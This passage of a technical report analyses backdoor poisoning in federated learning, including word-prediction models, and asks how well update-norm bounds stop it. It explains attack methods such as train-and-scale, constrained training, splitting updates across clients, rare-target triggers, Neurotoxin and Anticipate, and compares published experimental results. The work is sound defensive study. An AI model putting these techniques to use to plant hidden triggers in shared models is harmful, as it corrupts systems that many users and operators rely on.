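If the suspicion is wrong, a temporary suspension does less harm to a client than a permanent one. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that judges each client over an interval of updates and, if it suspects an attack, ignores that client for the next interval. If a norm filter delayed its response in this way, an attacker who sent updates of several sizes in one interval would learn only that something in the series had raised suspicion. The server would still have to reject each oversized update as it arrived, because otherwise the probes would themselves be attacks. The method also lets a compromised client return after its suspension, and it assumes that clients hold similarly distributed data, which they often do not.

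Rejecting updates silently does honest clients no harm beyond the rejection itself, except that they never learn something is wrong. A phone with a faulty learning rate could keep sending useless updates for months. The operator can log rejections and, if it can identify the clients, investigate those whose updates are often rejected.

Lowering S after a suspected probe makes the attacker's estimate too high until the attacker measures S again. The lower bound also restricts honest clients' updates in every round, which can weaken security. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that defences often reject legitimate updates, which holds back valid changes to the global model and helps the attack. Honest clients whose data would correct a backdoor can help only if the server accepts their updates.

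Tighter control over who may join makes each probe harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. Such checks take effort to maintain and may exclude honest people with old or modified phones. They also do little against an attacker who has broken into a genuine device.

An operator can also remove the attacker's reason to probe by clipping oversized updates instead of rejecting them. But the attacker then gets the full influence that the bound S allows without having to estimate S.

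## How updates inside the bound can still plant a backdoor

A norm bound limits how far each update can move the global model, but not in which direction. An attacker can send updates at the maximum norm that all point in the same direction. In the running example, one attacker who does this with updates of norm 2 moves the model the required 0.5 in 25 rounds, while honest updates that point in unrelated directions barely move it in the attacker's direction. In practice, honest clients' updates also counteract the backdoor if their data contradict it, and this often determines whether the attack works.

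Lowering the bound cannot remove the problem entirely. *Hammer and Anvil* argues that any filter that lets the model learn has to accept some updates, so it will also accept a backdoor update that deviates little enough from honest ones. However, a backdoor update that passes the filter may be too small to have a lasting effect.

### Scaling a finished update to the bound

The simplest method ignores the bound during training. The attacker trains a backdoored model v from the current global model wₜ, then multiplies the difference by

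γ = S / ‖v − wₜ‖

so that the update has norm S. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this train-and-scale. If v lies 0.5 from the global model and S = 2, the factor γ is 4. Averaging over 100 clients then moves the global model by 0.02, or 4 percent of the way to v. Model replacement would need a factor of 100.

Backdoor accuracy may not rise steadily as the global model moves toward the attacker's model. In the 2018 image experiments, which had no norm bound, it fell after the attack and then recovered without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that most models very close to the attacker's lack the backdoor, but that once the attacker has moved the global model in that direction, training is likely to converge on a model that has it. An operator who tests for a backdoor immediately after a suspicious round could therefore miss it.

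### Training within the bound

Projected gradient descent takes the limit into account from the start, because the best direction for a short move may differ from the best one for a long move. The attacker trains on the backdoor examples, but whenever the local model moves further than a set radius from wₜ, the attacker pulls it back to that radius and continues training. The result is the best backdoored model the attacker can find within the permitted distance.

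Sun and colleagues set the radius to S divided by the factor the attacker later uses to offset averaging, which is 2/100 = 0.02 in the running example. The attacker trains a model within 0.02 of wₜ and multiplies the change by 100, which gives an update of norm at most 2. If the honest updates cancel, the next global model is the one the attacker trained. The attack therefore works in one round only if some model within 0.02 of wₜ has the backdoor, and in this example none does.

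In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) also tested a version without the final scaling. The attacker trains within a radius of S and sends the result unscaled. Averaging shrinks the update's effect, so the attacker relies on taking part repeatedly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a softer constraint, which they call constrain-and-scale. The attacker minimises

α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (anomaly penalty)

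where the classification loss covers both ordinary and backdoor examples, and α sets how much accuracy matters compared with looking normal. The penalty can measure the norm or any other property the server checks. The method is therefore most useful against filters that look beyond length.

### Dividing the work among several clients

If z compromised clients each send an update of norm S in the same direction in one round, they move the global model by zS/100. With S = 2, 25 of them can cover the distance of 0.5 in a single round. Fifty could do it with updates of norm 1, the median for honest clients, and a norm filter would not flag any of them. In one word-prediction test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed five compromised clients out of 100 to reach 50 percent backdoor accuracy with updates of ordinary norm.

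How easily an attacker can arrange this depends on how the server selects clients. To average three compromised clients per round of 100, an attacker needs about 3 percent of the population. In a population of ten million phones, that is 300,000, far more than the 1,000 that Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate allows. In a group of 100 banks that all take part in every round, the attacker needs only three.

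A server that also compares updates with one another may detect several that point in the same direction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the attacker can avoid this by splitting the change into parts at right angles, one per client. Under a norm bound, however, updates at right angles move the model less than updates in the same direction. Twenty-five updates of norm 2 at right angles to one another add up to a vector of norm √25 × 2 = 10, rather than 50, and so move the model by only 0.1.

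The attacker can also split the trigger among compromised clients. In this distributed backdoor attack, as Abacha and Cordeiro describe it, each client trains on one fragment of a pixel pattern. No single update contains the full pattern, but the global model learns to respond to it. The backdoor can persist even if only some of the compromised clients take part in a round.

### Why a small change can be enough

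How far the model has to move depends on what the backdoor must change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this for their word-prediction model by varying a backdoor that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They replaced the last word of the opening, the predicted word, or neither, and recorded the norm of the update needed for high backdoor accuracy. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the number of clients that would have to share the update if the server enforced a bound of 15.

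| Last word of the opening (uses in the data) | Predicted word (uses in the data) | Update norm | Clients needed at a bound of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is (8.6 million) | palatable (1,000) | 89.5 | 6 |
| is (8.6 million) | delicious (11,000) | 53.3 | 4 |
| looks (250,000) | delicious (11,000) | 45.7 | 4 |
| is (8.6 million) | amazing (1.1 million) | 37.3 | 3 |
| tastes (11,000) | delicious (11,000) | 26.7 | 2 |

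A backdoor needs a smaller update when the opening is rare, because the model has learned less about what should follow it. It also needs a smaller update when the predicted word is common, because the model already predicts that word often. Replacing "is" with "tastes" halves the norm. These norms include a scaling factor of 80, so the backdoored models were only 0.33 to 1.12 away from the global model. The five examples come from one model and one dataset. Planting several backdoors at once required updates with larger norms.

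Wang and colleagues proved a more general result about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Roughly, if small changes to the inputs can fool a model, a small change to the model can make it misclassify the original inputs.

The proof changes a single layer with weight matrix W. Let x be the values that enter this layer for a backdoor input, and x + e the values that enter it when someone has altered the input adversarially. The attacker looks for a change D to the matrix that meets two conditions:

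- For every backdoor input, Dx = We. The layer then responds to the unaltered input as it previously did to the altered one.
- For every ordinary input, Dx = 0, so the layer's response stays the same.

The later layers don't change, so the network misclassifies the backdoor inputs and treats the ordinary ones exactly as before. The smallest D that meets both conditions satisfies

‖D‖ ≤ ε · √n / s

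Here ε is the limit on the size of the adversarial alterations, n is the number of backdoor inputs, and s is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the values entering the layer for all the inputs. s is close to zero when some inputs give the layer nearly the same values. With ε = 0.1, n = 100 and s = 2, the change has norm at most 0.5. With s = 0.2, the limit rises to 5. Wang and colleagues state the result for the operator norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, but the same steps give the same limit for the L2 norm that a filter measures.

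The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and uses ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero.
- Each weight matrix has an operator norm of at most 1, so no layer magnifies a change in its input.
- An adversarial alteration smaller than ε exists for every backdoor input and produces the label the attacker wants.
- At the changed layer, the vectors x for all the inputs, ordinary and backdoor, are linearly independent.

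The last assumption is very restrictive because a layer that receives 512 values can have at most 512 linearly independent inputs. The theorem can therefore cover at most 512 examples at that layer, far fewer than most training sets contain. The result gives a reason to expect small backdoors, but an operator cannot use it to work out how small they are in a particular model.

The theorem also concerns the change in the global model, and a client has to send an update with a much larger norm to produce that change. It doesn't show that the backdoor would survive further training. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that a trigger that works like an adversarial perturbation may only push inputs across a decision boundary, without creating a backdoor that withstands later honest updates.

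The proof also shows that the norm of D must be at least ‖We‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any backdoor input x and ordinary input x′. The more closely a backdoor input resembles an ordinary one inside the network, the larger the change has to be. Wang and colleagues take this as support for choosing unusual inputs as targets.

Wang and colleagues found it easier to plant the same backdoor in wider networks, which have more spare capacity, but narrower networks were less accurate on the main task.

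### Repeating the attack over many rounds

An attacker who cannot finish planting the backdoor in one round can send another update in the same direction when next selected. The simple model below shows how the effects add up. It uses the invented figures from the running example and does not describe any measured system.

Let dₜ be the distance the global model has moved in the backdoor direction by round t. In each round, z attackers add zS/100, and honest training removes a share ρ of the distance already covered:

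dₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ) · dₜ + zS/100

The distance stops growing when honest training removes as much as the attackers add, which happens at

d = zS / (100ρ)

The backdoor works if d passes 0.5. The table starts from d = 0, and its last column gives the highest bound that would keep d from ever passing 0.5.

| Share removed per round (ρ) | Attackers in every round (z) | Where d levels off with S = 2 | Rounds until the backdoor works | Highest safe bound |
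|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | never | 5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 18 | 1.67 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.0 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 3.0 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 25 | none |

With ρ = 0.1, one attacker fails however long the attack lasts, but three succeed. With ρ = 0.02, one attacker succeeds after 35 rounds. The operator could prevent this by lowering S to 1, the median norm of honest updates, but that would noticeably hurt honest clients. Stopping three attackers would require a bound of 0.33, which is below the norm of nearly all honest updates. The earlier estimate of 25 rounds assumed that honest clients removed none of the backdoor.

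The share ρ also determines how long a backdoor lasts once the attackers leave. At ρ = 0.1, d falls from 0.6 to below 0.5 within two rounds, so the three attackers have to keep taking part. At ρ = 0.02, d takes 35 rounds to fall from 1.0 to below 0.5.

An attacker whom the server selects once in 100 rounds is in a much weaker position. At ρ = 0.02, honest training removes 87 percent of each update's effect before the attacker's next turn, and d never exceeds 0.023. Repetition would work at that rate only if ρ were about 0.0004 or less. Wang and colleagues report, however, that attackers who took part very rarely, in tests that went down to once in 100 rounds, planted their backdoors gradually if training ran long enough. Most of their tasks had only ten clients per round, which gives a single update ten times the weight it has in the running example.

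A backdoor that grows slowly can mislead an operator who runs only a short test. In experiments on federated fine-tuning, *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports a backdoor whose accuracy rose from 27 to 31 percent between rounds 40 and 50 and was still rising when the run ended. The paper suggests that growth was slow because the clients trained only the final part of the model.

The share ρ probably falls near convergence, when honest updates overwrite less. If ρ halves while S stays fixed, d can grow twice as large.

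The model also assumes that ρ does not depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, but *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports evidence that it does. With plain federated averaging, backdoor accuracy took 53 rounds to settle below 25 percent after a continuous attack ended, and 250 rounds after an attack that injected the backdoor sparsely and gradually. A patient attacker may therefore do better than the model predicts.

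### Why honest training removes rare backdoors slowly

Honest clients do not know about the backdoor, so they remove it only if training on their own data happens to change the model's behaviour on the attacker's inputs. If many clients hold correctly labelled 7s, each round of training corrects a model that reads 7s as 1s, and ρ is large. It is small when almost no clients hold the inputs the attacker chose, because little then corrects the model.

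Lycklama and colleagues compared the two cases by planting backdoors in a single round without a norm bound. Honest clients' updates almost completely removed a backdoor with a common target within a few rounds. A backdoor with a rare target, the European style of 7 in handwritten digits, lasted at least 200 rounds. Backdoors that targeted images of random noise, which are even further from honest data, also lasted many rounds. Backdoor accuracy is not the same as the distance d, so these results do not give values for ρ, but they show that ρ can differ widely.

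The structure of a model can also help a backdoor with a rare trigger last longer. In the 2018 word-prediction model, 94 percent of the parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Clients changed only the embeddings of words in their own data, so they seldom changed those of words in a rare trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with common triggers or rare predicted words tended to fade sooner. These backdoors also need the updates with the largest norms, so an attacker who chooses a rare trigger and a common predicted word can use a smaller update to plant a backdoor that tends to last longer.

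Wang and colleagues call backdoors that target rare inputs edge-case backdoors. They define an edge case as an input whose probability is very low but not zero, because a server can more easily detect inputs that never occur naturally. Their examples include photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels as trucks, and 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s. The attacks weakened when honest clients were given some of the same images with correct labels, but remained fairly strong when those clients held half of the images.

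A backdoor with a rare target affects few inputs, which limits its value to some attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the errors can fall mainly on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting. An attacker who can alter inputs when the model is in use can also get around the limit by adding a pixel pattern to common targets. Lycklama and colleagues found that common targets with such a pattern behaved like rare ones, because honest data contain no images with that pattern.

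Lycklama and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way models learn rare examples. Images and text include many kinds of example that occur only a few times, and a model has to memorise some of them to handle them correctly. A server that stopped a few clients from teaching the model anything unusual would also stop honest clients from teaching it their own rare cases.

### Neurotoxin: avoiding the parameters that honest clients change

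Some attacks make a backdoor last longer by choosing where in the model to put it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) begins with a backdoor that depends on a single parameter. If honest training also updates that parameter, each later round may overwrite the attacker's value, so the value is less likely to survive as rounds go on.

A small number of parameters, however, account for most of the norm of honest clients' combined update. A Neurotoxin attacker looks at how the global model changed in the previous round, assumes that honest clients will keep changing the same parameters most, and confines the malicious update to the others. In the simple model, this lowers ρ without making the update any longer, so a norm filter cannot detect this.

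Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker left for which its accuracy stayed above 50 percent. In all their experiments, the server clipped updates to the smallest bound that did not impair convergence. The table shows lifespans for next-word prediction on Reddit posts.

| Trigger | Clients per round | Rounds with an attacker | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
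|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 10 | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| One common word | 10 | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three words | 100 | 150 | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin helps most when the trigger is a common word, because honest clients would otherwise overwrite the backdoor quickly. A common trigger therefore does not guarantee a large ρ.

If an attacker using Neurotoxin avoids too many parameters, the backdoor becomes hard to fit using the remaining ones, and its lifespan falls. Neurotoxin also cannot help an attacker whose backdoor never works. The attackers in the table took part in at least 80 rounds, far more than someone controlling a few compromised phones could expect.

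### Anticipate: planning for later rounds

In 2019, Sun and colleagues suggested that an attacker who expected to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy than projected gradient descent. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents one, called Anticipate. The attacker chooses an update that should still work after honest clients have trained the model further, rather than the one that works best immediately.

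1. The attacker drafts an update and simulates the rest of the round, using its own clean data to imitate honest clients.
2. It simulates several more rounds in which only honest clients take part.
3. It measures how well the backdoor and the main task work after each simulated round, adjusts the draft to improve the total, and repeats the process.

The attacker then sends an update that satisfies the norm bound. The simulation steers the attack towards changes that honest training is likely to leave alone, so the attacker can find durable parameters without an explicit rule such as Neurotoxin's. The simulation does not have to be very accurate. On CIFAR-10, where honest clients held 500 images each, the attack still worked well when the attacker had only 100. When Wen and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the attack failed to model honest clients.

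Wen and colleagues' main tests used ten clients per round and one attacker, who took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500. In one image experiment, Anticipate's backdoor accuracy was still 60 percent after 2,000 rounds, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary attack scaled to the bound. Neurotoxin also made the ordinary attack last longer in this setting, but it planted the backdoor slowly. An attacker whom the server selects at random seldom sees the previous round's update, so Wen and colleagues had to use the attacker's own data to estimate which parameters Neurotoxin should avoid. Adding Neurotoxin to Anticipate slowed the attack without making the backdoor clearly more durable.

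Large phone deployments are less favourable to Anticipate than these tests. In the tests, the attacker took part in one round in five during the attack, not one in 100. The attack also weakened as clients' data became more uneven and as the number of clients per round grew. With over 20 clients per round, it needed more than 100 turns. A small group of organisations that all take part in every round is much closer to the conditions in which the attack succeeded.

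## When norm bounds stopped backdoors in experiments and when they did not

Published experiments seem to disagree about whether a norm bound stops backdoors, but most studies that reach opposite conclusions used attacks that differed in more than the bound. In 2019, Sun and colleagues stopped a backdoor on a handwriting dataset with a bound of 3. A year later, Wang and colleagues planted one on the same dataset under a tighter bound of 2, but their attack also differed in other ways.

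### Several attackers in one round

An attacker who controls enough clients in a round can plant a backdoor in that round, even if every update has an ordinary norm. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues described earlier, five attackers among 100 clients reached 50 percent backdoor accuracy in a single round. That is high for this task, since the model predicts the next word of ordinary text correctly at most about 20 percent of the time.

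Results varied with the sentence. Some backdoors needed almost no change to the global model, while others never reached full accuracy because averaging with the honest updates destroyed part of them. The researchers report that the method also works on CIFAR-10 photographs, with one or two attackers among ten clients.

In tests of private training, 50 attackers among 1,000 clients planted some of the backdoor sentences. The attack still reached 25 percent backdoor accuracy when the server bounded update norms at 15 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the average. Lower bounds and stronger noise defeated the attack but also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

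The distance each backdoor had to move the model may explain why the outcome depended on the sentence. If 50 clients each send an update of norm 15 in the same direction and the server takes a plain average of 1,000 updates, they move the model by 50 × 15/1,000 = 0.75. The backdoored word-prediction models described earlier lay between 0.33 and 1.12 from the global model, so a move of 0.75 would be enough for some backdoors but not others.

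These results are stronger evidence against loose bounds than against tight ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided not to base the bound on the median because they expected a large loss of accuracy. The experiment they cite replaced the average with a median-based aggregate, which cut word-prediction accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent. Clipping updates to a multiple of the median norm is different because the server still averages them. They also measured backdoor accuracy immediately after the attack, so these tests do not show how long a backdoor planted under a bound would last.

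### Rare targets and a patient attacker

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker less influence in each round but more time. One attacker took part in every tenth round, and the server clipped updates to a fixed bound. They tested three tasks:

| Task | Clients per round | Bound | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 2 | Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 2 | 7s from old Swedish church records labelled as 1s |
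| Sentiment of tweets | 10 | 1.5 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative |

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, attackers who trained their model to stay within a set distance of the global model got past clipping on all three tasks. Attackers who only poisoned their training data also succeeded, though clipping slowed both kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues report their results as curves, without exact percentages, so the results can't be compared precisely with those of other studies.

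The contrast with the 2019 experiment is sharpest on the digits. Both studies used 3,383 clients, drew 30 per round and tried to turn 7s into 1s. If all clients' updates are weighted equally, the attacker whom Sun and colleagues stopped could push the model by 3/30 = 0.1 in every round. The later attacker could push it by 2/30, but only in every tenth round, which averages about 0.0067 per round. The later attack succeeded even though its average push was a fifteenth as large.

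The target probably explains most of this. Many honest clients had ordinary 7s with correct labels, while almost none had the old Swedish ones. Other details may also have helped the attacker. For example, Wang and colleagues weighted each client by how much data it held, which could have given the attacker more than one thirtieth of the weight.

### The same bound against both kinds of target

Lycklama and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking the same models with both kinds of target. The common targets were ordinary 7s and green cars, and the rare targets were European-style 7s and Southwest planes. The server set the bound at 1.5 times the median norm in every case.

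| Attack | Handwritten digits, 30 clients per round | CIFAR-10, 40 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| Common target, one attacker in every round | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Common target, two attackers in every round | Close to zero | Low |
| Common target, many attackers in every round | Above 50% with 8 attackers | Above 50% with 20 attackers |
| Rare target, one attacker in a single round | Failed | Failed |
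| Rare target, one attacker in every round | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |

The table gives backdoor accuracy. With one attacker in every round, changing only the target turned a failed attack into a successful one. The bound still prevented the attacker from planting the rare backdoor in a single round, so it took many.

Backdoors were easier to plant when their targets were even further from honest data. When the attacker chose images of random noise, the model learned them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. Adding an artificial pixel pattern to common targets, which makes them behave like rare ones, raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

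Common targets became vulnerable once attackers supplied a large share of each round's updates, about a quarter on the digits and half on CIFAR-10. With that many updates, they had little need to scale them up. Attackers who only poisoned their data reached at least 60 percent of the backdoor accuracy of those who crafted their updates directly. The bound removed much of the advantage of model poisoning, but it could not stop a large group of malicious clients from planting a backdoor.

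Data poisoning also worked against rare targets, with at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning. This seriously limits norm filters, because the norm of an update trained normally on false examples may be no larger than that of an honest update.

Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound cannot prevent a continuous attack on a rare target. They argue that a bound is still worth having, because without one a single client could replace the model in one round.

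### One attacker in a small group

In *Hammer and Anvil*, the fully informed attacker controlled one of 20 clients. Norm clipping lowered its backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 99.6 percent to 90.5 percent, averaged over three runs. With eight attackers, backdoor accuracy was almost 100 percent.

The paper gives no value for the bound, so its result is hard to compare with the one in which a bound of 1.5 times the median stopped one attacker among 40. The attacker among 20 clients had two advantages. It supplied one twentieth of the updates in each round instead of one fortieth, and it probably used an artificial trigger, as in other tests in the paper. If so, the backdoor had a rare target, and the result agrees with what Lycklama and colleagues found for rare targets.

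In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker far fewer advantages. The attacker controlled one of 100 clients, knew nothing about the defence and attacked for only 50 rounds. The server drew ten clients at random each round, so the attacker could expect to take part about five times. The attacker trained on images with a small pixel pattern in one corner and did not scale up its update.

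The attack differs from others in how it optimises its pattern. The attacker makes several copies of the global model, trains each one differently to imitate the variety among honest clients, and adjusts the pattern until all the copies respond to it. Qin and colleagues compared this attack with Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, and with A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its pattern. The table shows backdoor accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 model.

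| Attack | Compromised clients out of 100 | No defence | Bound of 1.0 | Bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 23.7 |
| A3FL | 5 | 100 | 100 | 79.4 |
| DOPA | 1 | 100 | 100 | 90.6 |

A bound of 1.0 almost completely stopped ten attackers using Neurotoxin but had no effect on one attacker using A3FL, which optimises its trigger pattern. A bound of 0.1 prevented most of A3FL's success with one attacker, but not with five. The experiments don't show how much such a tight bound would slow training, because they started from an already trained model. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a bound of 1.0 already slowed the training of a similar model.

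The DOPA figures partly measure a weakness that ordinary training leaves in the model, rather than a planted backdoor. When Qin and colleagues tested one of their optimised patterns on a model that had never received a poisoned update, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 50.4 percent of the time. No filter on updates can prevent these errors, because they occur without any poisoned update.

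On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the pattern seems to have had little effect by itself. Backdoor accuracy was below 1 percent when the server used Krum, which selects a single update close to its neighbours, but 90.5 percent with norm clipping. The poisoned updates must therefore have caused most of the backdoor accuracy under clipping, which failed to stop them. All the experiments used one random seed, which matters because success depends on about five randomly timed turns.

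### Attacks on overall accuracy are easier to stop

The main evidence that simple bounds are enough in practice comes from a 2022 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues. They modelled large production systems with realistic shares of compromised clients and found norm bounding highly effective. However, their attacks aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy, not to plant backdoors.

Lycklama and colleagues repeated the strongest of those attacks in their own set-up and varied the bound. They ran the attack for 500 rounds and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

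| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed L2 bounds that kept the loss below 6% | Below 10 | Below 20 |
| Median-based bounds that kept the loss below 6% | Below 15 times the median | Below 15 times the median |

The attack became effective only when the bound reached about 30 times the median, but backdoors with common targets already had considerable success at 15 times. A bound that protects overall accuracy can therefore be much too loose to stop a backdoor.

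A likely reason is that an attack on overall accuracy conflicts with nearly everything the model learns from honest clients, so every honest update helps repair the damage. A backdoor conflicts only with honest examples that resemble its target, and there may be hardly any of these if the target is rare.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates of how many clients an attacker could control are relevant to backdoors, because they concern the attacker's resources and not the goal of the attack. Their findings on attacks are not results about backdoors.

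### What realistic numbers of attackers could achieve

Suppose attackers control a share q of all clients and the server selects m clients at random. A round then contains qm attackers on average, each with a weight of 1/m. If all of them send updates of norm S in the same direction, they push the model by an average of

qm · S/m = qS

per round. The number of clients per round cancels out. Larger rounds weaken each attacker but also include more of them, so over a long attack only the share q matters.

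The successful attacks in these experiments needed a large share of the clients. To average five clients in each round of 100, an attacker must control 5 percent of the population, or 500,000 phones out of ten million. One attacker in each round of 30 corresponds to 3.3 percent, and one in each round of 40 to 2.5 percent. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller share, with one attacker in every tenth round, which corresponds to 1 percent with ten clients per round and 0.33 percent with 30.

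Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for 0.01 percent of clients to be compromised in model poisoning. At that rate, with 100 clients per round, an attacker would need about 50,000 rounds to get the 500 turns that the rare CIFAR-10 backdoor took. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that common image and word-prediction tasks converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds.

Waiting for a lucky round would not help either. Even an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the population would get five or more clients into a round of 100 only about once in 290 rounds. With 0.1 percent, this would happen about once in 14 million rounds.

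Lycklama and colleagues argue for norm bounds in large deployments because the server will probably select a compromised client at some point, and without a bound that client could replace the model in a single round. A bound forces the attacker to participate persistently, which they estimate would require controlling more than 1 percent of clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest systems.

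The argument is weaker for data poisoning, for which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a share of up to 0.1 percent realistic. Wang and colleagues planted the rare digit backdoor with an average share only about three times as large, so the safety margin is small. The comparison is rough because the bounds, models and weights would differ.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also dispute that attackers will be so few. They call 5 percent a realistic threat because federated learning is meant to work with untrusted devices. Their figure is 500 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate for model poisoning. Which figure is closer to reality depends largely on how clients join. Breaking into hundreds of thousands of genuine phones would be very difficult, but registering that many fake clients might not be if the server admits anyone.

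The argument does not apply to a small group of organisations. If 20 hospitals take part in every round and an attacker compromises one, the attacker controls 5 percent of the clients in every round. Under these conditions, one attacker reached 90.5 percent backdoor accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

The simple model from the previous section brings these results together. In that model, the global model eventually moves a distance of about

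d = qS/ρ

in the attacker's direction. Here q is the attackers' average share of the clients in a round, and ρ is again the share of the backdoor's progress that honest training removes each round.

Four differences between the experiments affect this formula:

- **Attackers per round.** More attackers raise q. They can also finish the attack in a single round, before honest training has time to respond.
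- **How often they take part.** An attacker in every tenth round has a tenth of the average influence of one in every round. A long attack with few attackers can still succeed if ρ is small.
- **Rare or common target.** ρ is large for common targets and small for rare ones, so even a slow attack on a rare target can build up.
- **How loose the bound is.** A higher S lets each attacker do more. What counts is the bound compared with honest norms, and a fixed number can mislead.

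In the digit experiments, for example, Wang and colleagues used a bound of 2, which was lower than the bound of 3 in the 2019 study. Lycklama and colleagues found that 1.5 times the median was between 0.24 and 0.86 on the same dataset, so the bound of 2 was roughly two to eight times as high as a median-based one, although differences in local training make the comparison approximate. A tighter bound would have slowed the attack on rare 7s but probably not prevented it, since an attack on the same kind of target succeeded under the median-based bound.

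The formula also shows why tightening the bound is a poor defense when the target is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.1 for a common target and 0.005 for a rare one. With q at 1 percent and S = 2, d is 0.2 for the common target and 4 for the rare one. To reduce d to 0.5 for the rare target, the operator would have to lower S to 0.25, a quarter of the median honest norm in the running example.

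The DOPA results suggest that the distance the model has to move also matters. Neurotoxin, A3FL and DOPA all faced the same bounds and the same honest clients, but the attacks with optimised patterns succeeded where Neurotoxin failed. If the model already partly responds to a pattern, poisoned updates don't have to move it as far. In the running example, such a pattern lowers the distance of 0.5, which helps the attacker as much as a looser bound would.

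These experiments trained fairly small image and text models. None fine-tuned a large language model, so an operator cannot determine from the results which bound would work for one.

The table sets out the main results by the four differences. "Median" means the median norm of the updates in the round.

| Study and task | Attackers and clients per round | Rounds with attackers | Target | Bound | Backdoor accuracy |
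|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 | Every round | Common | 3 | Attack stopped |
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 | Every round | Common | 5 | Attack not stopped |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | 5 of 100 | One | Chosen sentences | Within the honest range | 50% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, private word prediction | 50 of 1,000 | One | Chosen sentences | 15, with noise | High for some sentences |
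| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | Every tenth round | Rare | 2 | Backdoor planted gradually |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 | Every tenth round | Rare | 2 | Backdoor planted gradually |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 | Every round | Common | 1.5 × median | Below 10% |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 8 of 30 | Every round | Common | 1.5 × median | Above 50% |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 | Every round | Rare | 1.5 × median | 50% after 75 rounds |
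| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 40 | Every round | Common | 1.5 × median | Below 10% |
| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 40 | Every round | Common | 1.5 × median | Above 50% |
| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 40 | Every round | Rare | 1.5 × median | 50% after 500 rounds |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 20 | Every round | Probably an artificial trigger | Not given | 90.5% |
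| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 when selected | About 5 of 50 | Optimised pixel pattern | 1.0 | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 when selected | About 5 of 50 | Optimised pixel pattern | 0.1 | 90.6% |

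## Adding other defences to the norm bound

In the simple model of a long attack, the global model ends up shifted by about qS/ρ in the attacker's direction, and a norm bound limits only S. Other defences act on q or ρ. Filters that compare updates with one another are meant to keep the attackers' updates out of the average, which would lower q, the attackers' share. Noise and fine-tuning are meant to remove the backdoor faster than honest training does, which amounts to raising ρ.

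### Random noise

The easiest defence to add is random noise. After clipping and averaging the updates, the server adds a small random number to every parameter, without having to identify the compromised clients. The noise slightly damages everything the network has learned. Honest clients repair the damage to the main task in the next round, but they have little data that would restore a rare backdoor, which is probably why noise helps.

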